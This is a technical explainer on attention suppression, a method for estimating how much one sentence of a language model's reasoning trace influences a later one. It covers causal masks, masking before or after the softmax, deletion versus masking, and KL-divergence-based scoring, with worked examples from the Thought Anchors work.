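# Measuring how one sentence influences another in a transformer by suppressing attention

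## What is being measured, and the parts of a transformer involved

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. The trace often runs to a hundred sentences or more. Following it, or finding where it went wrong, requires knowing which earlier sentence a later one relied on. Attention suppression is a technique for estimating this. The researcher blocks the model's access to one earlier sentence (the source sentence), leaves the text unchanged, and records how much the model's predictions for a later sentence (the target sentence) change. A larger change means a stronger estimated influence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version.

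One of their traces shows why reading the text is not enough to tell which earlier sentences influenced a later one. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. It then converts the number to decimal, uses that to calculate the binary length, gets 19, and writes that there is a discrepancy. That sentence clearly relates to both answers, but by then "20 bits" has appeared in three sentences and "19 bits" in two, and the wording doesn't show which of the five the model used.

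Here, "relied on" means only that the model would have predicted the target sentence differently if it had not been able to read the source sentence. This describes the model's computation, so a sentence can be a logical premise of a later one and still have no measurable influence on it if the model got the same fact from somewhere else.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again.

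*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all current language models use this architecture. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every part of every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving probabilities that add up to one.

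The feed-forward part handles each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, and attention suppression depends on this. Any information from the source sentence in the target sentence's vectors must have arrived through attention, either directly or via the positions in between.

### Attention and the causal mask

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, every position produces three vectors from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another determine how strongly the first reads from the second, and the value is what it reads. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with the mask written in as a term M, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is:

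$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The product of Q and K gives a score for every pair of positions. Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key vector, keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax turns each position's scores into attention weights, which add up to one. The position receives the average of the value vectors under those weights, and a further matrix maps this average back into the residual stream.

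The mask M is zero where one position may read from another and minus infinity where it may not. Language models use a causal mask, which blocks every position from reading later ones, since otherwise the model could copy the token it has to predict. Suppose a position scores 0 against the token before it, 1 against itself, and 2 against the token after it. Without a mask, the weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding minus infinity to the third score makes its weight exactly zero, and the other two weights rise to 0.27 and 0.73. Researchers use the same method to cut any connection they choose, including connections to earlier tokens.

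An attention edge is the link by which one position reads from an earlier one in a given head and layer. The main model in *Thought Anchors*, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, so 1,920 edges link each pair of tokens.

### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing means running a model over existing text and recording its prediction at every position, instead of having it generate new text. Because of the causal mask, each prediction depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a single pass over a finished trace gives all the predictions.

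The text can also come from another model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave three successive training checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct each other's written working for addition problems. All three were more accurate when given the last checkpoint's working. This suggested that the later training had improved the written reasoning more than the model's ability to use it.

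Attention suppression uses teacher forcing so that the runs with and without suppression contain exactly the same tokens, which lets the researcher compare predictions position by position. However, this also means that the model's changed predictions never affect the tokens that follow. Dalton tested suppression both on fixed text and while the model wrote its own continuation, and the results did not always match. The earliest checkpoint had lower scores than the last one on fixed text, yet suppression disrupted both checkpoints' newly generated answers to a similar degree. Dalton tentatively suggests that shifts too small to matter on fixed text can build up when the model generates its own text. The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because the test on generated text removed two adjacent pieces of working and the scores on fixed text came from removing one.

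### Why sentences

A transformer's architecture has only tokens, so a researcher who wants larger units, such as sentences, has to choose them. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A trace of that size has about 8.9 million pairs of an earlier and a later token, but only about 10,300 pairs of sentences, which is few enough for a person to look at as a picture.

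Their own argument is that a single token such as "6" or "the" means little by itself, while a sentence is more coherent and often matches what a language model picks out when asked to list the steps of an argument. Paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps.

Sentences correspond only loosely to steps. In the trace about binary digits, "Let me check that" counts as one sentence, and so does a line that computes 16³ and then 16⁴. Many models also don't write in sentences. Dalton's model did its sums under headings and in bullet points, so he treated each heading, each bullet point and each sentence within a paragraph as a separate unit. A score for a "sentence" therefore depends partly on how someone divided the text.

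### Why attention weights do not show influence

Bogdan and colleagues reject the inference that a sentence relied on whatever it attended to most, because attention weights "do not measure causality". This method would take the least computation, since the model computes the weights anyway, but there are several reasons to reject it.

Ferrando and colleagues point out that an attention weight multiplies a vector, so the size of a token's contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2. A heavily attended token can therefore contribute very little. Even a large contribution may not change the output, because later layers don't use it or because another position supplies the same thing. If two positions hold identical value vectors, a head can shift all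 its attention from one to the other without changing what it passes on.

The problem gets worse with depth. In the first layer, the vector at a position represents little besides the token there. In later layers, it also contains information from every position it has attended to, so when the model attends to the third mention of "20 bits", it may be using information that came from the first.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this mixing without intervening on the model. They treated attention as a network of links from each layer to the one below, and added a link from each position to itself to represent the residual stream. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path from a deep layer to an input token and sums over all paths. A path with weights 0.5 and 0.4 therefore contributes 0.2. (This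 is unrelated to rollouts in the sense of continuations sampled from a model.) Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow the network could carry. The same path could carry up to 0.4, the capacity of its narrowest pipe.

To see whether this helped, they trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between those changes and each attention measure, averaged over 2,000 examples.

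| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention weights are informative in the first layer but close to useless in the next few. Both corrections do much better in the upper layers, although the results vary a lot between examples.

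It is doubtful how far this carries over to reasoning traces. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, with a sentiment task and input gradients as the yardstick instead, all three measures had correlations between 0.08 and 0.14. Both models were also encoders, which have no causal mask. With a causal mask, almost every position can read the first few tokens and hardly any can read the last few, so both methods favour the start of the text unless the researcher corrects for it. The computation for attention flow also grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it infeasible for a trace of 4,000 tokens. More basically, both methods still assume that the weight on a link measures how much information passes through it, and that assumption is in doubt. Abnar and Zuidema themselves had to intervene, by altering the input, to test their corrected weights, so it seems simpler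 to intervene from the start.

### From attention knockout to sentence pairs

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention to study how a model completes a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The subject ("Beats Music") comes early in the prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, and information can move between the two only through attention. For a chosen pair of positions, they set the mask to minus infinity in every head of a layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They called this attention knockout, borrowing the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does.

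Geva and colleagues ran the experiment on about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. Blocking attention in one layer at a time might miss information that crosses over several, so they blocked it in a window of neighbouring layers (nine of GPT-2's 48, five of GPT-J's 28) and moved the window up through the model. Blocking the last token from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from reading the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position before information about the subject. Attention weights alone could not have established this, because the conclusion depends on how the prediction changes when the information is missing.

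*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapted the technique to Mamba, a family of models without standard attention, and again found that cutting off the subject in the later-middle layers hurt the answer. In one version of Mamba, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, a result the researchers could not explain. Since a cut can help a prediction as well as harm it, a measure of influence should detect changes in either direction.

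Endy and colleagues cut attention links from one token to one other token, as Geva and colleagues had done. They mention a variant by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that hides one token from all later ones, which is closer to what Bogdan and colleagues do with sentences in *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and colleagues stop all later tokens from attending to the source sentence, in all heads and layers at once, and compare the model's predictions across each later sentence. They do not present this as an extension of attention knockout, but it is the same kind of operation. Geva and colleagues tracked a single prediction and could tell at which depth the information arrived. Suppressing attention in all layers does not show this depth, but it yields a score for any pair of sentences in a trace of thousands of tokens.

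## Suppressing attention to one sentence, step by step

Attention suppression requires a finished reasoning trace, the model that wrote it, and access to the model's attention code. The researcher runs the model over the trace once normally, then once more for each source sentence, hiding that sentence from everything after it. The June 2025 version of *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, describes this in a few sentences and gives no formula for the mask, so anyone who reimplements the method has to decide several details, some of which change the scores.

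### The procedure

The first step is to split the trace into sentences and record which tokens belong to each one. Splitting at every full stop works badly, because mathematical traces contain decimals and numbered lists, and some lines have no full stop. In the trace about binary digits, "So, the number is:" counts as sentence 18 and the sum after the colon counts as sentence 19. Some tokens also cross sentence boundaries. Many tokenizers merge a full stop with the line break that follows it, so the code needs a fixed rule for tokens that straddle two sentences. It should also keep the model's original tokens, since converting them to text and back can give a different sequence.

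An error of one token at the end of a sentence's recorded range could matter a lot. When Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they also blocked attention to all the subject's tokens except one. If GPT-2 could still attend to the last subject token, its prediction usually stayed the same. If it could attend only to an earlier one, the probability of the right answer typically fell by 50% to 100%. Only the last subject token can attend to all the others, so it can hold information about the whole phrase. The full stop at the end of a sentence may hold information about the whole sentence in the same way. If the recorded range leaves it out, later tokens may still be able to get much of the sentence's content from it.

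Next, the model runs a baseline pass over the prompt and the trace with its usual causal mask, and the code stores the log-probabilities at every position. The prompt must be included because the model wrote the trace in response to it. For a trace of 4,208 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, the baseline alone contains about 210 million numbers, so it makes sense to compare each suppressed run with the baseline immediately and keep only the results of the comparison.

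For each source sentence, the code then masks attention from all later positions to the source's tokens, in every head of every layer, and reruns the model on the same trace. It compares the new predictions with the stored ones using the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and averages the result over the tokens of each later sentence. The last sentence has nothing after it, so a trace of 144 sentences takes one baseline pass and 143 suppressed passes.

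In pseudocode, with positions counted from zero and slices that exclude their endpoint, as in Python:

```
tokens, ranges = tokenize_and_split(prompt, trace)
baseline = log_softmax(model(tokens, causal_mask))

for s in all trace sentences except the last:
    a, b = ranges[s]                  # first and last token of the source
    mask = copy(causal_mask)
    mask[b+1 : , a : b+1] = -infinity # rows: later queries; columns: source keys
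    changed = log_softmax(model(tokens, mask))   # every head, every layer

    for t in all sentences after s:
        c, d = ranges[t]              # first and last token of the target
        score[s, t] = compare(baseline[c-1 : d], changed[c-1 : d])
```

The slices in the last line start at c−1 because the model predicts each token at the position before it. When the source sentence comes immediately before the target, as with sentences 12 and 13, the model predicts the target's first token at the source's last token. That position can still attend to all of the source, so the prediction doesn't change and the divergence is zero. Bogdan and colleagues average the logarithms of the divergences, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the code has to skip that token or add a small constant before taking logarithms.

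### The mask

Suppose the source sentence s runs from token a to token b. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the mask is:

$$M^{(s)}_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>i\\[2pt] -\infty & \text{if } a\le j\le b \text{ and } i>b\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the ordinary causal mask, and the second line prevents all tokens after the source sentence from attending to it. The table shows the full mask for a six-token text in which tokens 3 and 4 form the source sentence. Rows are the attending positions, and columns are the positions they attend to. Only the bold entries differ from the causal mask.

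| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 (source) | Key 4 (source) | Key 5 | Key 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Query 2 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Query 3 (source) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Query 4 (source) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Query 5 | 0 | 0 | **−∞** | **−∞** | 0 | −∞ |
| Query 6 | 0 | 0 | **−∞** | **−∞** | 0 | 0 |

In a real trace the block is much larger. An average sentence in the traces of Bogdan and colleagues has about 29 tokens. If it is halfway through the trace, around 2,100 tokens follow it, so about 61,000 pairs are blocked. Across 1,920 heads, suppressing the sentence cuts roughly 117 million attention edges.

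Geva and colleagues used the same kind of mask for attention knockout. They describe it as "zeroing-out" edges, but their formula adds minus infinity to the score before the softmax. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) describes setting attention weights to minus infinity, which is impossible because a weight always lies between zero and one. Its formula also puts the minus infinity in the mask. The wording matters to anyone working from a description without the formula, because zeroing a weight after the softmax is a different intervention.

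### Before or after the softmax

In this example, a position can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first token is the source. The table compares the attention weights under the two methods.

| | Source token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suppression | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Minus infinity before the softmax | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
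| Zero after the softmax, no rescaling | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 |

With the mask before the softmax, the two remaining weights keep their ratio but become almost three times as large. In general, if α_j is the original weight on token j and α_S is the total original weight on the source, the new weight on every other token is:

$$\alpha'_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_S}$$

So the size of the side effect depends on how much attention the source received. If a head put 2% of its weight on the source, the other weights grow by about 2%. If it put 90% there, the other weights become ten times as large, and the head passes on a strong signal from tokens that had received little weight.

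Setting the source's weight to zero after the softmax avoids this, since every other token contributes as much as before. But the weights no longer add up to one, so the head's output shrinks. If the three tokens have values of 10, 4 and 1 (single numbers here instead of vectors), the position receives 7.72 without suppression, 3.19 with the mask before the softmax, and 1.07 with the zero after it. The last two differ by exactly the factor 1 − α_S, or 0.335. With vectors, the two methods' outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length. This holds for one head given the same inputs. Once the first layer's outputs differ, so do the next layer's queries and keys, and the two runs diverge.

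Both methods change something besides removing the source. Zeroing after the softmax better measures what the sentence contributed to a given head, because it subtracts only that contribution. Masking before the softmax better measures what the model would predict if it couldn't attend to the sentence, and it keeps the weights adding up to one, as they always did during training. Attention suppression is meant to measure this change in prediction, so masking before the softmax seems the better default. Bogdan and colleagues describe "masking all attention" to the sentence, which suggests the same choice, but they don't specify in the June 2025 version where they apply the mask. Researchers who compare scores from two implementations should check that both suppress attention at the same point.

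### Attention inside the source sentence

The mask above lets the source's tokens attend to each other. If suppression covers every layer and head, this choice has almost no effect on the scores, because later tokens never attend to the source's positions. It can affect only the prediction of the first token after the source.

Leaving these connections intact also avoids a numerical error. If the source comes at the start of the text and the code also blocks its tokens from attending to themselves, the first token has nothing left to attend to. Every score in its row is minus infinity, so the softmax divides zero by zero and returns "not a number". This spreads to later positions even though their weight on that token is zero, because zero times "not a number" is still "not a number". Many programs prevent this by using a very large negative number in place of minus infinity.

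The choice matters more when suppression covers only some layers. Later tokens can then attend to the source in the remaining layers, and the information they get depends on whether the source's tokens could attend to each other. Blocking attention among the source's tokens would damage the source's representations as well as hide them from later tokens, and the score would mix the two effects.

### Which later tokens to block

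Bogdan and colleagues block every token after the source from attending to it. Geva and colleagues blocked only the last token of the prompt, and Wadhwa and colleagues did the same for questions with a supporting text. Wadhwa and colleagues gave Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", each preceded by a GPT-4-written passage that contained the answer exactly once. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject of the question lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%. Blocking it from attending to the answer in the passage lowered the probability by about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

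In the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, the tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt ("is located in the city of") could still attend to the subject, and the last token could still attend to those tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that the last token uses information only from the passage, not the subject. Blocking attention to the subject from all later tokens removes this indirect path.

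An intermediate option for reasoning traces is to block attention to the source only from the positions that predict the target sentence. The sentences in between can still attend to the source and pass its content on, so the score measures only the source's direct influence on the target. This option also needs a separate pass for every pair of sentences, or about 10,300 passes for a trace of 144 sentences. Blocking all later tokens gives one source's scores for every target in a single pass, which is a major reason to use it.

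The first token of the whole text needs special care. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position substantially lowered the probability of the right answer, whichever token was there. When they repeated their main experiment without blocking that position, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the rest of the prompt shrank from around 20% to less than 5%. Some of the original effect therefore came from blocking the first position and had little to do with what the words meant.

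A sentence in a reasoning trace never includes the first token, because the prompt comes before it. The problem can arise when the source sentence is part of the prompt, for example when a researcher wants to know which given fact a later sentence depends on. In that case, leaving the first token readable is a simple precaution.

### All layers or a window

Suppressing attention to the source sentence in all layers guarantees that no later token attends to it directly. With a narrower window, later tokens can still attend to it in the other layers. Geva and colleagues compared windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same overall pattern in nearly all of them, except that blocking the relation ("is owned by") in GPT-2 with a one-layer window produced no significant change. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers. A researcher who had tested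 only single layers could have wrongly concluded that the relation didn't matter.

Wider windows also produced larger drops. Geva and colleagues expected this, since cutting more edges keeps the model from "contextualizing the input properly". If suppressing attention to a sentence in all layers has a large effect, some of that effect may therefore come from general disruption as well as the loss of the sentence's content.

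Windows are useful for finding the depth at which information arrives. Moving a nine-layer window through all 48 layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would take 48 passes per source sentence, or nearly 7,000 for an average trace, so this is more practical for a few sentences than for a whole trace. Layer numbering also needs care, because the attention part of layer 10 reads vectors that layer 9 produced, and confusing the two shifts the whole window by one layer.

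### Attention code that does not accept a custom mask

Ordinary attention code computes the full table of weights for each head. For 4,208 tokens, that table has 17.7 million entries, and the 40 heads of one layer together need about 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. FlashAttention, the best-known fast alternative, processes the scores in blocks and never stores the whole table. Its standard interface can turn the causal mask on or off but doesn't accept a custom mask. Depending on the surrounding software, a custom mask may cause an error, trigger a switch to slower code, or be ignored. An ignored mask is dangerous because the program runs normally and gives an influence of zero for every pair of sentences.

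The simplest solution is to use the slower code, which most libraries still provide. The baseline pass should then use it too, because two implementations of the same formula round differently, and the differences would show up as divergences where there should be none. Averaging logarithms makes this worse, since an increase from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 changes the logarithm by the same amount as an increase from 0.01 to 1.

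A researcher can get the same effect without a mask by removing the source sentence from the model's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens during generation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The researcher runs the model up to the end of the source sentence, deletes that sentence's keys and values from the cache in every layer, and then runs the rest of the trace with its original position numbers. The softmax then runs only over the remaining keys, so later tokens can't attend to the source, and the attention weights are the same as with a mask of minus infinity.

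The researcher can test any of these methods by replacing the source sentence with the same number of arbitrary tokens and repeating the suppressed run. If the suppression covers all heads and layers, the replacement can't affect any position after the source, so predictions at those positions should be identical in both runs apart from rounding. If they differ, information from the source is still reaching later positions. This test doesn't detect a mask that blocks too much. Comparing the original suppressed run with the baseline detects some of these errors, because predictions at positions up to the end of the source should match.

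### Deleting the sentence instead

A researcher could also delete the source sentence and run the model on the remaining text. The October 2025 revision of *Thought Anchors* mentions this as a variant of the method. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz used it in *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, a five-day project on how R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasons about invented criminal cases. They chose deletion because it was easier to program, and they note that it differs from masking only in the position information of the tokens after the deleted sentence.

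Suppressing attention to a sentence in all heads and layers gives the same result, apart from rounding, as deleting the sentence and keeping the remaining tokens' original position numbers. With both methods, later tokens can attend to every token before them except those in the source sentence, and tokens before the source sentence could never attend to it.

Normally, though, deletion renumbers the later tokens, and the effect depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so every token after the deleted sentence starts with a different vector. Most recent open models, including the Qwen and Llama families, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This makes the attention score depend on the distance between the two tokens, and deleting a sentence changes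 only the distances between tokens before it and tokens after it.

If the source sentence has 29 tokens, the average length, the token just before it and the token just after it are 30 positions apart. Masking keeps this distance, while deletion makes the two tokens adjacent. This affects attention heads that mainly attend to the token directly before the current one. At the first token after the source, such a head can attend to the end of the previous sentence as usual if the source was deleted. If the source was masked, the nearest earlier token it can attend to is 30 positions away, which would not happen in ordinary text.

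Masking leaves a gap in the text but keeps every remaining token in its original position, so a changed prediction can't be due to renumbering. Deletion closes the gap by shifting all the later tokens, which gives the model an ordinary sequence. It also works with any attention code, and even with a model available only through an outside service, as long as the service returns probabilities for a supplied text.

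Masking a sentence damages the meaning of the text as much as deleting it does. In the trace about binary digits, sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, and sentence 14 begins "Let's try that approach". Masking or deleting sentence 13 leaves "that approach" with nothing to refer to.

Deleting the source also shifts all later tokens earlier by its length, so the code has to realign them with the baseline before comparing predictions. The code should remove tokens rather than characters, because retokenizing the shortened text can change the tokens around the cut.

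The more important limitation is that deletion removes the sentence for every later token, in every layer and every head. A mask can hide the sentence from only one target, in a window of layers, or in a single head. A researcher can use either method to compute an influence matrix over a whole trace, and can measure how much the renumbering matters by running the deletion twice, once with the original position numbers and once with the new ones. Finding where in the model the influence travels requires masking.

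## Turning changed predictions into an influence score

The baseline and suppressed passes each give a probability distribution at every token of the target sentence. An influence score compares the two distributions at each token and averages the results into one number. The choices of comparison and average both affect which pairs of sentences score highest.

### KL divergence at one token

Let P be the baseline distribution and Q the suppressed one. The KL divergence with the baseline first is:

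$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The baseline gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppression changes these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is then:

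$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.392-0.139-0.069=0.184$$

Putting the suppressed distribution first gives 0.192. The order matters because the divergence is an average weighted by the first distribution. Define a token's surprise as minus the logarithm of its probability. With the baseline first, the divergence is how much more surprising tokens drawn from the baseline distribution are, on average, under the suppressed distribution than under the baseline. Reversing the order swaps the roles of the two distributions.

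The gap between the two orders can be much larger than in this example. Suppose a model with access to the source sentence assigns 99.9% probability to "19" as the next token and 0.1% to "20", and without the source it assigns 50% to each. The baseline-first divergence is 0.69 nats. The reverse is 2.76 nats, because it gives half the weight to "20", which had a probability of only 0.1% in the baseline.

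Bogdan and colleagues describe their score as the divergence "between a token's logits and its baseline logits", and in a summary on the Alignment Forum as the divergence "relative to no suppression". Neither phrase makes clear which distribution comes first in the divergence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the unmodified run first. That order seems better here too, because the baseline model wrote the trace, and the score then measures how badly the predictions made under suppression fit the kind of text the model normally writes.

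KL divergence compares probabilities, not logits. The code stores the probabilities as logarithms because one that rounds to zero in the suppressed run would make the divergence infinite. An exact calculation needs the probability of every token, so it isn't possible with external services that return only the few most likely tokens.

KL divergence is also not a distance in the geometric sense. *Learning to Infer* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, notes that it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a direct change can have a larger divergence than the sum of the steps along the way. Suppose hiding one sentence moves a prediction from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), and hiding a second sentence as well moves it to (0.05, 0.95). The divergences are 0.14 and 0.23 for the two steps, but 0.83 for the whole change. A researcher therefore can't estimate the effect of hiding two sentences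 together by adding their separate scores.

### From tokens to a sentence

If the target t has n tokens, and D_k is the divergence at token k when the source s is hidden, the log average that Bogdan and colleagues use is:

$$I(s,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in t}\ln D_k$$

Exponentiating this average gives the geometric mean of the divergences, which is easier to read. For example, if a target has two tokens with divergences of 1.0 and 0.0001, the plain mean is about 0.5. The logarithms are 0 and −9.21, which average −4.61, so the geometric mean is 0.01 and the target gets the same score as one with two tokens at 0.01 each.

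The log mean is useful when a few tokens have divergences thousands of times larger than the rest, because the largest value then mostly determines a plain mean. The log mean describes the typical token, but researchers often care about a different one. In the trace about binary digits, sentence 43 reads "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits", and nearly everything it contributes to the argument is in the number 19.

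The following table compares two invented target sentences of ten tokens. In the first, one token has a divergence of 2 and the other nine have 0.001. In the second, all ten have 0.003.

| Way of combining tokens | One decisive token | Small change everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2.009 | 0.030 |
| Plain mean | 0.201 | 0.003 |
| Geometric mean (log averaging) | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Maximum | 2.000 | 0.003 |

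Only log averaging ranks the second sentence higher. Log averaging could favour targets that repeat the source's wording, since many of their tokens change a little. JeaniceK and colleagues, who used the same log average on legal reasoning, found a strong link between two sentences, 16 sentences apart, that both contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". They suspect that this link and several others come from attention heads that copy repeated phrases.

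Log averaging is also sensitive to tokens whose divergence is zero, such as the first token of a target that directly follows the source. If a 29-token target has a divergence of 0.01 everywhere else, skipping that token gives a geometric mean of 0.01. Replacing the zero with 0.000001 gives 0.0073, and using 0.0000000001 gives 0.0053. Skipping the token is safest, because replacing the zero with a constant changes the scores of adjacent pairs only.

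Unlike the log average, the plain sum of token divergences is a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence between the two runs' distributions over whole sentences. By the chain rule, that divergence equals the average sum of token divergences over sentences sampled from the baseline model. The sentence in the trace is one such sample. This would hold only roughly for the traces of Bogdan and colleagues, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, settings that make likely tokens likelier and exclude the least likely ones.

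The researcher can save the token divergences and try every average in the table without running the model again. A typical trace produces about 300,000 divergences, which take up almost no space.

### How the written words dilute the score

Because teacher forcing supplies the target sentence's own words, the later ones are partly predictable from the earlier ones in either run.

In the trace about binary digits, sentence 12 mentions a "leading zero that might affect the bit count", and sentence 66 gives the explanation: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." If hiding sentence 12 makes the model less likely to produce this explanation, the change should appear mostly at the word "leading". Because that word already points to the explanation, "zeros" is then easy to predict whether or not sentence 12 is hidden, and "are not counted" is not much harder.

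Suppose the token from the worked example above, with a divergence of 0.184, opens an eight-token sentence. The other seven tokens each have a divergence of 0.0001 because both runs predict them equally well. The sum is still about 0.18, but the plain mean falls to 0.023 and the geometric mean to 0.00026, about 700 times less than the first token's divergence. Dilution is therefore mostly a problem of averaging. The sum includes the full divergence at the token where the model decides the content, and the later tokens add almost nothing to it.

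Scoring only the first few tokens of each target doesn't solve the problem, because the decisive tokens in some sentences come late. Sentence 60 reads "So, 419,430 in decimal", and an earlier partial sum in the same calculation was 419,424. The two numbers share their first four digits, so a model that confused them would go wrong only near the end of the number.

An alternative is to use the largest divergence in the sentence, or the average of the largest three or four. This detects decisions wherever they occur, but long sentences have more chances to produce a high value by accident. It also gives more weight to choices that don't affect the meaning. If the baseline gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Therefore" 0.4, and suppression changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.192 nats. That is about as large as in the worked example, even though either word would start the same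 sentence. Bogdan and colleagues state that their method assumes token logits "accurately capture a sentence's semantic content", but this assumption can fail when the model is choosing between synonyms.

### Support and inhibition

KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the source made a token more or less likely. If a token has a probability of 0.7 with the source and 0.4 without it, the source supported that token. If the probabilities are the other way round, the source inhibited it. In the three-token example, the first case scores 0.184 and the second 0.192, although the effects are opposite. A high score for a pair of sentences means only that the source changed the predictions, and it may have done so by making the target less likely.

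Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the same property in a related technique, which overwrites some of a model's internal vectors with vectors from another run. Some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely, so harmful and helpful heads can cancel out in a metric that only tracks the right answer. KL divergence prevents this by counting every deviation as positive, but this also means "tracking lots of variation we may not care about". Zhang and Nanda get a sign from KL divergence by using three runs and measuring whether overwriting a component moves an altered run closer to the clean one or further away. Attention suppression has only a baseline and one suppressed run, so it can't get a sign this way.

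The most direct way to recover the sign is to look at the token that actually stands in the trace. If x_k is that token, the change in its log probability is:

$$\Delta_k=\ln Q(x_k)-\ln P(x_k)$$

A negative value means suppression made the written token less likely, so the source supported that token, while a positive value means the source inhibited it. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling score also has a sign, but it requires the model to write many new continuations. The change in likelihood comes from the same two passes as the KL divergence.

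This measure is noisy because it uses only the written token and not the rest of the vocabulary. In the three-token example, its value is −0.560 if the trace contains the first token and +0.693 if it contains either of the others. Averaging these values with the baseline probabilities as weights gives −0.184, the negative of the KL divergence. The divergence is therefore the expected drop in log probability over all the tokens the model might have written, and the change at the written token is a single sample of that change. Positive and negative changes can also cancel over a sentence.

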